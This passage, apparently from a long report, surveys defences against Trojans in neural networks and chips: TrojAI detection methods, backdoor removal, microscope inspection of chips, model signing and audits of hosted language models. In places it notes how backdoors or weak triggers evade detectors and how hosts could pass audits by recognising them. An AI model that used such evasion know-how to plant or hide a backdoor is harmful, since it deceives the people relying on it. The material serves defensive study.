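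*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a more direct method, which uses the weights themselves as evidence and needs no knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs. Reese and colleagues explain how it works. The researchers subtract the weights of a reference model from those of each model and put the differences on a common scale. They select the 25 groups of weights that best separate clean models from poisoned ones, and from these the 1,000 most informative individual weights. They then fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each selected value *x*<sub>*k*</sub> by a coefficient *w*<sub>*k*</sub>, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

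*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*)</sup>)

This simple method scored 0.99 for traffic-sign classifiers and 0.97 for question answering. It scored only 0.52, an almost complete failure, in the February 2023 object-detection round, which mixed several architectures and datasets.

### When all the models have the same source

Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained from scratch for the same task can end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning an existing model usually changes its weights only a little. Reese and colleagues found that Trojans were significantly easier to detect when all the models in a round came from one known source, because a detector could examine how each model differed from that source.

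Suppose, as an invented example, that a weight is 0.500 in the source model, that honest fine-tuning typically changes it by up to 0.005, and that a backdoor raises it to 0.520. The backdoored value stands out when compared with the source. Among models trained from scratch, the same weight might be anywhere between −1 and 1, so 0.520 would look ordinary.

Subtracting the reference raised the linear method's ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in the August 2022 round for object detection and from 0.90 to 0.97 for question answering. Sorting each group of weights by size removes the problem of neuron order, but it also discards the information about where each weight was. In an outside competition with models trained from random weights, sorting improved the results from 0.54 to 0.87 for a classifier of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one type of traffic-sign classifier. In TrojAI's September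 2022 round for traffic signs, it made them worse, from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another, probably because models with a common ancestor still have their neurons in the same places, which makes the discarded positions useful.

NIST trained models from scratch where it could, because a common source made detection too easy. Training the language models from scratch was too expensive, so they were all fine-tuned from existing ones. A common source is realistic if an attacker downloads a well-known model, adds a backdoor and posts the result under a similar name. A detector can't rely on one when the supplier trained the model from scratch or won't say where it came from. Real fine-tuned models also differ from their source for many legitimate reasons, and a detector has to learn what those differences look like.

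### Why large models are harder

In a test that kept the dataset and trigger type the same, ICSI's detection accuracy fell as the models grew. A small network has little spare capacity, so adding a backdoor requires relatively large changes to individual weights, whereas in a large network many tiny changes can together produce the same behaviour. When a large network is trained for a simple task, many of its weights also contribute little to normal performance, and a backdoor can use them without affecting that performance.

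Size may be only part of the explanation. A larger model also gives a classifier more features, so it needs more example models to learn which ones matter. Large example models are expensive, and the teams had fewer of them. The first language-model round offered 12 models for training, compared with 1,656 in a 2021 round for small text classifiers. Either way, the buyer of a large model is worse off, and Reese and colleagues conclude that models are growing faster than the defences are improving.

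### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to an input that activates a hidden behaviour. For an image classifier, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Choose a possible target, such as "speed limit", and collect clean images that the model assigns to other classes.
2. Put the same small patch on all the images and run them through the model.
3. Calculate the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's score for the target.
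4. Change the patch in the direction that raises the score, keep it as small as possible, and repeat.
5. Do the same for other targets, and flag the model if a suspiciously small patch is enough to produce one of them.

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 on which many later ones build, expresses this as a search for the mask *m* and pattern *d* that minimise

average of *L*(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *d*), *t*) + *λ* · |*m*|

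Here *x* is a clean image, *f* is the model and *t* is the target. The mask *m* determines how much of each pixel the pattern covers, and |*m*| is its size. *L* is small when the model outputs the target, and *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small patches. A class that needs a much smaller patch than the others is probably the target of a backdoor.

A recovered trigger is better evidence than an unusual statistic, because the user can put it on new images and see how the model responds. But finding a trigger takes far more computation. A group at Purdue University cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods by concentrating on targets whose patch was already small or shrinking quickly.

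Text poses a different difficulty because no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so there is no gradient to follow from one to the other. The Purdue group's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them gradually. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the highest probabilities. PICCOLO achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 text models.

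Object detectors are slow to scan because a single image contains many possible objects and positions. Existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, while the rules of one round allowed ten minutes. The Purdue group's ODSCAN starts with many positions and soon drops the unpromising ones, which cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

The following table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in rounds with results for both.

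| Round | Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Traffic-sign classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detection, more varied models | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Navigation agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Navigation agents, varied surroundings | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detection | 0.99 | 0.99 |
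| February 2024 | Detection of malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The last column includes some related methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. For example, the one for navigation agents measures how strongly small changes in the surroundings affect an agent's decisions. Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion was best in every round, and both did poorly on network traffic. Trigger inversion has the clearest advantage in the varied object-detection round, where weight analysis had no consistent reference. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially for larger models.

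Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and always the same, and it can fail if several triggers lead to the same output or if the trigger resembles ordinary data. Researchers in the programme also showed that an attacker can build a backdoor that evades gradient-based searches.

### Perfect scores on language models

For language models, the Purdue group's method, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each entry in the model's vocabulary as the first piece of a response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. A model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the beginning, even without the trigger. BAIT reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round, and so did an SRI method that looked for memorised text.

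These scores are less conclusive than they appear because the test set had only 12 models, all versions of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and the planted responses were fixed sentences. BAIT averaged 0.98 on a larger collection of 125 models, but the group had made most of them itself.

The programme's testers then took the four detectors that had earned perfect scores and tried them on models whose triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. In the earlier round for question answering, a similar change had lowered the median score by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, so weak backdoors are a realistic threat.

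Reese and colleagues themselves call large language models an unsolved security problem. They point out that the number of possible text inputs is enormous and that a trigger can be an abstract topic or the course of a conversation. The trigger scanners of 2026 address part of this problem.

### Detectors outside their own round

A detector is overfitted if it has memorised its training examples instead of learning what backdoors have in common. In the image round of February 2021, three early entries from a team including Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the training models but badly on both secret sets, the test set and the holdout set. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but well enough on the secret ones to meet the round's target. In the cases the testers examined, detectors did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently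 not tuned them to the secret test models.

Good results in one round often didn't carry over to the next, even when the task was similar. The testers ran detectors from three consecutive image rounds on the models from all three. A detector from Arm and the University of California San Diego did well in its own round, the middle one, but poorly in the rounds before and after. The Purdue and Rutgers team's detectors became more general over time. Across the programme, many detectors still worked when the architecture or dataset changed, but they were very sensitive to how the testers had trained the models, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

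Moving a method to a different type of model was harder still. One SRI method scored 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers and 0.91 on malware detectors, but 0.51 on the object detectors of February 2023. A method's general idea usually carried over, but the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it.

Combining detectors from different teams improved detection. In the image round of December 2020, a classifier that used 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148. Combinations of a single team's detectors were, on average, 0.08 to 0.23 worse. Detectors built in different ways evidently make different mistakes, so a buyer has reason to use more than one. But the classifier still had to learn from models already known to be clean or Trojaned, and its success in one round doesn't show that it would work on an unfamiliar type of model.

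### Trojans that nobody planted

A model with no planted Trojan can still learn misleading shortcuts from its training data. If nearly all the cows in its training images stand on grass, it may rely on the grass to recognise cows. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural Trojans, or natural vulnerabilities, because someone could exploit them much like a planted trigger. In one of their examples, a model learns from aerial photographs that schools have football pitches. An army could then disguise a base as a school by building a pitch on it.

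Researchers from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory examined clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged, to see whether natural Trojans caused false positives. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. They had often had stronger adversarial training, in which a model is trained on deliberately altered inputs. In one text round that used 11 datasets, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews. These patterns did not hold in every round, and they do not show what caused the mistakes.

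In a second experiment, the researchers searched directly for natural triggers by optimising small patches for the traffic-sign classifiers of September 2022, both clean and poisoned. Some of the patches for poisoned models were copies of the planted triggers. Apart from these, no patch of the same size and position as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted ones worked almost always. They concluded that natural vulnerabilities had not distorted the results of the round.

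This conclusion is hard to extend to other rounds. Only one of the 108 clean test models in the September 2022 round was wrongly flagged by half of the teams, so there were hardly any false positives to explain. In their general lessons, Reese and colleagues write that natural vulnerabilities often did lead to false positives. The Purdue group had to develop a separate filter for them, which dismisses a recovered trigger if it only reproduces the ordinary differences between two classes. The filter improved one scanner's accuracy by between 17% and 41%.

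Whether someone planted the weakness may matter less to a buyer than in a competition. A patch that makes a safety system fail 70% of the time is dangerous even if nobody planted the weakness it exploits. But it would be unfair to accuse the supplier of sabotage on that evidence alone.

### Removing a Trojan

In its later stages, the programme turned to removing backdoors, both because discarding every suspect model would be expensive and because perfect detection is difficult, with a proof that some backdoors cannot be detected. The teams tried retraining models on clean data, cutting out suspicious neurons, and filtering the inputs. One method makes a model forget its task by training it on random labels, then reteaches the task from a small set of correct examples, in the hope that only the backdoor stays forgotten.

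Removal can fail in two ways: the trigger may still work, or the model may become less useful. The programme's score, Fidelity, takes both into account:

Fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ initial attack success) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Attack success is the share of cases in which the trigger works. If it falls from 95% to 19% while the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the first factor is (95 − 19) ÷ 95 = 0.8, the second is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9, and Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, the programme replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

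The highest Fidelity on the language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce is 0.5197, compared with 0.455 for NIST's own example program. In the winning entry, the triggers still worked about 66% of the time on average. The set also included clean models, which the programme scored only on how much of their ability they kept, so an entry that left them alone would get full marks for them. The winning score therefore doesn't mean that half of the backdoor behaviour was gone. The second-placed entry, from SRI, reduced attack success further, to 59%, but its models averaged only 0.52 on MMLU, compared with 0.58 for the winner's.

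Removal worked much better for image classifiers. SRI trained a separate network to correct a suspect model's internal signals and achieved a Fidelity above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for cutting out weights. SRI trained this network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and used 300 clean images for comparison. A buyer is unlikely to have such a collection for an unfamiliar model. Even after a successful repair, no method in the programme could guarantee that the Trojan was completely gone.

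### Weight statistics and power fingerprints

Weight analysis resembles the power fingerprinting of 2007. In both, a tester measures many items, learns how Trojan-free ones vary, and looks for a small deviation that this variation does not explain. Agrawal and colleagues also had to average out measurement noise, which is unnecessary with weights because a file contains the same numbers every time it is read.

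Honestly trained models vary because of their random starting weights, training data and training settings. This variation is the counterpart of process variation in chips, but it is much wider. Two chips of the same design have the same gates in the same places, while two networks trained from scratch may do the same job with different weights in a different order. Models fine-tuned from one source model are more like chips made from one set of masks. Subtracting the source model's weights, much as one subtracts the average power trace for chips, removes what the models share and leaves only the smaller differences between them.

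The labelled clean models take the place of the clean chips. A buyer can confirm that a few chips are clean by taking them apart, but no such test exists for a model. NIST knew which models were clean only because it had trained them. A buyer who receives a single large model has no batch to compare it with, and training hundreds of similar models would usually cost far more than the purchase. Most of TrojAI's weight classifiers also needed poisoned examples and may miss kinds of backdoor that those examples didn't include, whereas power fingerprinting needs only clean chips and flags anything unusual.

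The programme's San Diego team compared parts of a single model with one another, much as Du and colleagues compared regions of a single chip. In the last layer of a classifier, each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger can turn any input into one particular class, the classifier must assign a much wider range of inputs to that class than to the others. The sum of that class's row therefore tends to be unusually large, and a standard outlier test can detect it. But the normal spread between rows depends on the architecture and the dataset, so the team still recommends using clean and poisoned networks to set the threshold. Du and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the regions of a chip.

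## Comparing a chip with its design under an electron microscope

The power fingerprints of 2007 depended on taking a few chips apart and checking them against the design, but Agrawal and colleagues only simulated this step. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) tried it on four real chips. When they first posted the paper, they wrote that the basic techniques were well understood, but that public case studies describing the whole process and sharing the data were lacking.

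In this method, the golden reference is the layout file. The inspector examines the chip without running it, so being dormant does not help hide a Trojan.

### Forty changes in four layouts

The chips came from four generations of manufacturing, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes that make finer structures. Chips like these consist largely of standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each carry out a simple operation such as AND or NOT. Filler cells, which contain almost nothing, occupy the gaps between them.

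The researchers could not build Trojans into finished chips, so they changed the designs instead. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips for his doctorate, altered the layout files after the chips had come back from the factory. The others then looked for differences without knowing what he had changed or where. To imitate an added cell, he put filler in the file where the chip has working logic. To imitate a replaced cell, he put in a different type of cell of the same size. The comparison works the same way whether the chip or the file has changed.

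The four chips had 16 additions and 24 replacements in total, or 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells. These totals use the results table in the study's slides, which lists four additions and six replacements per chip. An early slide reverses those two numbers, but the dataset record by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, confirms the table.

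### From chip to picture to alarm

The standard cells are in the lowest layer of a chip, under the wiring. Reaching them from the front would require stripping away the wiring, so the researchers worked from the back. They removed the silicon by milling and then etching with choline hydroxide, which destroys the chip, and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope.

The microscope sees only a small area at a time. The researchers took several thousand pictures, each overlapping its neighbours by 10%, and used software to stitch them together. They then had to lay the layout over the result so that every outline in the file fell on the right cell. A picture taken from the back is a mirror image, and small stitching errors had made the mosaic slightly trapezoidal, so shifting, turning and scaling the layout was not enough. The researchers used a perspective transformation,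 which in its general form moves a point (*x*, *y*) in the layout to

*x*′ = (*ax* + *by* + *c*) / (*gx* + *hy* + 1)

*y*′ = (*dx* + *ey* + *f*) / (*gx* + *hy* + 1)

The four corners of the chip provide eight coordinates in the picture, enough to calculate the eight constants *a* to *h*. The operator still has to make some adjustments by hand. According to the instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the software published with the study, this means looking at about every fifth picture, noting how far the outlines are off, and entering corrections. The operator also sets the thresholds for the alarms, and the instructions recommend spending no more than a day on fine-tuning.

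Once the outlines fit, the software cuts out a picture of each cell. Where the layout shows filler, the software looks for vias, the vertical metal connections between layers. Vias appear as bright round spots, and filler has essentially none, so a group of them suggests logic that should not be there.

For the other cells, the software uses template matching. It takes one cell of each type as a template and compares every other cell with the same label to it. A usual measure of similarity is the correlation between the two pictures:

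*r* = Σ(*a*<sub>*k*</sub> − *ā*)(*b*<sub>*k*</sub> − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*a*<sub>*k*</sub> − *ā*)² · Σ(*b*<sub>*k*</sub> − *b̄*)²)

Here *a*<sub>*k*</sub> and *b*<sub>*k*</sub> are the brightness of pixel *k* in the two pictures, and *ā* and *b̄* are the averages. Suppose a template has four pixels with the values 10, 90, 10 and 90. A cell with 20, 100, 20 and 100 is brighter but has the same pattern, so *r* is 1. A cell with 90, 10, 10 and 90 has the same average brightness as the template but a different pattern, and *r* is 0. The software flags cells whose similarity is too low. Some cell types look so alike that the researchers added another comparison that uses only the vias.

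The template is a picture of a cell on the same chip, so the layout only has to supply the position and type of each cell. The published layout files contain little else, and the types have anonymous labels. A design house could in principle have an outside laboratory inspect its chips without handing over the full design. The weakness is the choice of template. Dorschel and colleagues note that the software used the first cell it found of each type, and if that cell were the altered one, all the unaltered ones would look wrong.

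### What the comparison found

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
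| False positives, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False positives, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Processing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Added cells were easier to find because logic cells look very different from filler cells. They are also more convenient for an attacker who wants to add a function without disturbing the existing circuit.

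Imaging took far longer than computation. The microscope needed 36 hours to image less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, a chip of 100 square millimetres would take one microscope about five months. The paper describes its method as scalable to large chips, which is fair for the software, but the imaging would need faster or additional microscopes.

### Why most of the alarms were false

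The software flagged 554 cells, of which 37 (about 7%) had been changed and 517 were false positives. But it wrongly flagged only one in every 6,600 unaltered cells, which Puschner called "a very good rate".

Both figures are correct, because altered cells were so rare. If *b* is the share of cells that are altered (the base rate), *s* the share of altered cells that the software flags, and *f* the share of unaltered cells that it flags by mistake, the probability that a flagged cell is really altered is

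*P* = *s* · *b* / (*s* · *b* + *f* · (1 − *b*))

In this experiment, *s* was 37/40, or 0.925, *b* was 40/3,410,580, or about 0.0000117, and *f* was about 0.000152. With these values, about 6.7% of alarms were correct. If half of all cells had been altered, more than 99.9% of the same software's alarms would have been correct.

The result also varied greatly from chip to chip. On the 65 nm chip, 10 of 16 alarms were real, compared with 7 of 367 on the 28 nm chip. With one altered cell instead of ten, the 28 nm chip would have produced about 360 false alarms and at most one real one. A clean chip would also have produced about 360, so a buyer cannot tell from the alarms alone whether a chip contains a Trojan.

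People therefore have to look at the flagged cells. *ChipSuite* can show them one at a time, and a few hundred pictures are manageable. A picture is easier to check than a power trace or a TrojAI score, because inspectors can often see why the software flagged the cell. For instance, dust or debris affected 161 cells. But a speck also hides whatever is under it, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck or hair can obscure a whole row. Inspectors can't resolve such a case from the picture and may have to destroy another chip.

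### Cells that look the same

The 2023 team hoped that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning would catch the three changes it had missed. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues, a group that includes three members of that team, found all 24 replaced cells using only the original images.

They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each type, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, to remove specks and other imaging artifacts. They then scored the similarity of two patterns as the share of vias that match, so 12 matches out of 16 give a score of 0.75. The older software flagged a cell if it didn't look sufficiently like its own type, whereas the new software flags it only if another type fits clearly better. Dirt makes a cell look less like every type, so it causes fewer false alarms under the new rule.

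For replaced cells, false positives fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, although Dorschel and colleagues write that three of the four chips improved. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software classified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods, since they fail for different reasons. Unlike the original test, the re-analysis was not blind, because pictures of the altered cells were already public.

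More troubling, the original score of 37 out of 40 may overstate how well the method would catch an attacker, because Moos placed his changes at random and an attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues looked for such cells by comparing all cell types with the same width but different functions. The 28 nm chip had five pairs with identical via patterns, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had several near matches. Most of the look-alikes were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

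Dorschel and colleagues then tested whether inspection would detect an exchange of cells within the ten most similar pairs. On the 90 nm chip, where the 2023 team had caught every replacement, template matching missed almost all of these exchanges. The new method caught nearly all of them except those in the identical pair. On the 28 nm chip, the new method failed for most cells in the five identical pairs. Dorschel and colleagues used exchanges of this type to design a processor Trojan that gives any program full privileges and that the inspection would not reveal.

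Better images can't fully solve this. Even after averaging has removed the noise, the cells at 28 nm resemble one another more than those in the older generations do, with a mean similarity of 0.5 compared with 0.35 to 0.37. More specialised microscopy can show differences in how the factory treated the silicon that ordinary images may miss, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be extremely costly across a whole chip.

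A designer can avoid the problem by not using the look-alike cells. An attacker could still insert them, but they would no longer resemble the cells they replaced. In a 28 nm processor design, leaving out the nine affected types increased area by only 0.013% and power use by only 0.022%. The designer has to do this before manufacture, so it doesn't help someone who buys a finished chip.

### One chip standing for many

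The layout file has to be free of Trojans and has to be the designer's own copy, since a copy from the foundry could contain the same alteration as the chip. Someone who buys a chip off the shelf usually has no layout file and so cannot make the comparison. The images also show only the lowest layers, so the comparison would not reveal a change confined to the wiring above them.

The buyer must also assume that the destroyed chip was like the ones in use. If only a share *q* of the chips contains the Trojan, the probability that *n* randomly chosen samples are all clean is approximately

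(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one chip in a hundred were infected, a random sample of ten would include no infected chips about 90% of the time. The buyer would have to destroy 299 chips for a 95% chance of including an infected one. Imaging alone, at 36 hours per chip, would take almost 15 months. Destructive inspection is therefore practical against an attacker who changed every chip, but not against one who swapped a few.

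Few organisations can do even the basic version of this comparison. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 publications on reconstructing circuits from finished hardware, describes preparation and imaging equipment that costs millions of dollars. The work also takes skilled staff, and often several samples, because a mistake in removing a layer can't be undone.

### Newer chips and X-rays

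The 28 nm generation dates from about 2010, and most published work covers nothing newer. Karadağ and colleagues found only four publications on chips with FinFETs, the upright transistors that manufacturers introduced around 2012 for generations of 22 nm and below. They found none on the design that began to replace FinFETs around 2022, and concluded that nobody can properly verify current chips. The gap may be narrower for the method described here, because their review leaves out studies devoted only to Trojans and because checking a chip against a known layout is easier than reconstructing an unknown circuit. But Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even more alike as they shrink.

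X-rays could image a chip without the need to strip away its layers. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional images of a microchip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Researchers made them at the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that collecting the data for one image took 40 hours, and that a stronger beam could in theory reduce this to an hour.

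However, the images cover very small volumes. According to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*, researchers using an earlier version of the technique had to cut out a pillar about 11 micrometres wide, which still destroyed the chip. Covering the area that the Bochum researchers examined on their 28 nm chip would take about 10,000 such pillars. A related technique, laminography, can image a flat chip without cutting it, and researchers have used it on a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Laminography also needs an accelerator, so for now it is not a routine way to check deliveries.

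## Comparing a model with a trusted copy

The Bochum researchers had to destroy a chip and work from imperfect pictures to compare it with its layout. A computer can compare two model files number by number without damaging either. What a comparison can establish depends on what the user has. Someone who downloads a model can check that the file is the one the publisher released. Someone who uses a model on another company's servers can only compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model can look for what the fine-tuning changed.

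### Signed model files

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Changing a single weight in a model changes its hash. A matching hash is therefore strong evidence that two files are identical, provided that the user got the expected hash from a reliable source. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page may also be able to replace the hash next to it.

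Digital signatures address this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the short pieces (tokens) that the model processes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard format for signing them together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

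1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file and writes the hashes into a list, the manifest.
2. It signs the whole manifest once and stores the signature separately, so the model files stay as they are.
3. The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

Because the signature covers the whole list, an attacker can't swap the tokenizer undetected, even if the weights stay the same. The format works with company certificates, plain keys and Sigstore, which ties a signature to an online identity so that the publisher doesn't have to look after a long-term key. The user still has to know whose signature to expect, because a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little.

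OpenSSF released the first full version of its signing software in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. NVIDIA, the clearest case of adoption, has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google (2025) announced plans to build signing into the upload process of model-sharing sites and to extend it to datasets.

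Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, points out that signing protects stored files but doesn't cover the answers of a hosted model or the origin of the training data. The original signature also stops applying once someone fine-tunes the model or converts it to another format. Whoever made the change can sign the new version, but the user then has to decide whether to trust that person too. The hash can't help with this decision, because a harmless conversion and a planted backdoor both change it.

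### Does a hosted service run the model it names?

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people pay a hosting company to run them. These users only send prompts and receive text, so they have no model file to check. The host can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights less precisely (in 4 bits instead of 16, for example), or by answering with a different, cheaper model.

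Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) showed in *Model Equality Testing* how a user could detect this. Language models usually pick each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so one model can give many answers to the same prompt. The user therefore collects several answers to each prompt from both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then runs a two-sample test to check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

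Gao and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. From this they calculated a distance between the trusted copy *P* and the service *Q*:

distance = *S*(*P*, *P*) + *S*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2 · *S*(*P*, *Q*)

*S*(*P*, *Q*) is the average similarity between an answer from *P* and an answer from *Q*, and the other two terms are the averages within each collection. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the service always answers "yes". Two answers from the copy match half the time, two from the service always match, and an answer from the copy matches one from the service half the time. The distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.5. If the service also gave each answer half the time, the distance would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.

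With small samples, the distance is rarely zero even for identical models, so the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the difference is probably not due to chance.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real difference about three times in four. The altered models were quantized or watermarked. Watermarking slightly biases a model's choice of words so that the host can recognise the text later. The test could also detect fine-tuning. After a Llama model was fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected, more than half the time, a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles.

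Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each service offered one of four Llama models, and the reference was the weights that Meta had published. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one of them differed from Meta's model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had substituted another model, because the test measures only the size of a difference, not its cause. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

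### Why honest copies give different answers

Honest copies can fail a simpler check, in which both copies always choose the most probable token and their answers must be identical. This can happen because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

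Different processors and programs split up a model's calculations in different ways, and the split can depend on how many requests a server handles at once. The resulting rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token a model chooses when two are almost equally probable. All the later tokens depend on that choice, so the answers from the model and its trusted copy may have little in common after that point.

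Hosts also choose settings that affect the answers much more, such as penalties for repetition, hidden instructions placed before the user's prompt, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The programmer Simon Willison notes that developers tend to publish open weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave conversions to others. An auditor has to decide which of these variations are acceptable. Gao and colleagues accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the weights and flagged a service only if it differed from both.

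*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for a much wider range of honest settings. It also deals with a host that sends only some requests, perhaps one in ten, to a cheaper model. The auditor uses a trusted copy to calculate how improbable each answer is and compares this with what is normal for the copy's own answers:

*z* = (surprisal of the answer − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

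The surprisal of a token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the token's probability under the trusted copy, and the surprisal of an answer is the sum over its tokens. An answer's score, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which its surprisal exceeds the mean. For example, an answer with a surprisal of 60 scores 4 if the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 5. An unusual but legitimate temperature setting shifts the scores of all the answers together. The auditor removes this shift by finding the temperature at which the scores average about zero, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many of these suggest that some answers came from another model.

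In tests with 200 requests, this method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It wrongly flagged each of the 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The test developed by Gao and colleagues detected none of the 10% substitutions when calibrated for the same honest settings. However, the new method failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It would also have flagged the model developer's own service if the calibration had not allowed for repetition penalties.

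A dishonest host may also recognise an audit and send only those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with a method that needs only one answer per prompt, so the requests look more like ordinary use. Reduced precision remains hard to detect reliably. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), success depends on the model, although its test correctly ignores small changes in temperature.

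### Checks from the model's maker

Some developers publish their own tests for hosting companies. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, started with a test of tool calls, which are the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes this test. The company released a broader set of tests with its K2.6 model in April 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported unexpectedly poor results from other companies' services, and that incorrect settings caused many of these results.

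The newer set has six tests. One checks that the host enforces the right settings, and the others cover reading text in images, understanding pictures, long math problems, tool calls and programming. Moonshot publishes its own scores for comparison, such as 98.4 on the AIME 2025 math test. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight processors each. The programming test is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the whole procedure.

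These checks help a host find its own mistakes, but a good score is weak evidence that the service runs the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models score almost the same as the originals on common benchmarks. Moonshot includes long mathematical problems partly because they can expose quantization damage that short tests miss. A host that knows the tests could still run the genuine model only for those tests.

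### Finding out what fine-tuning changed

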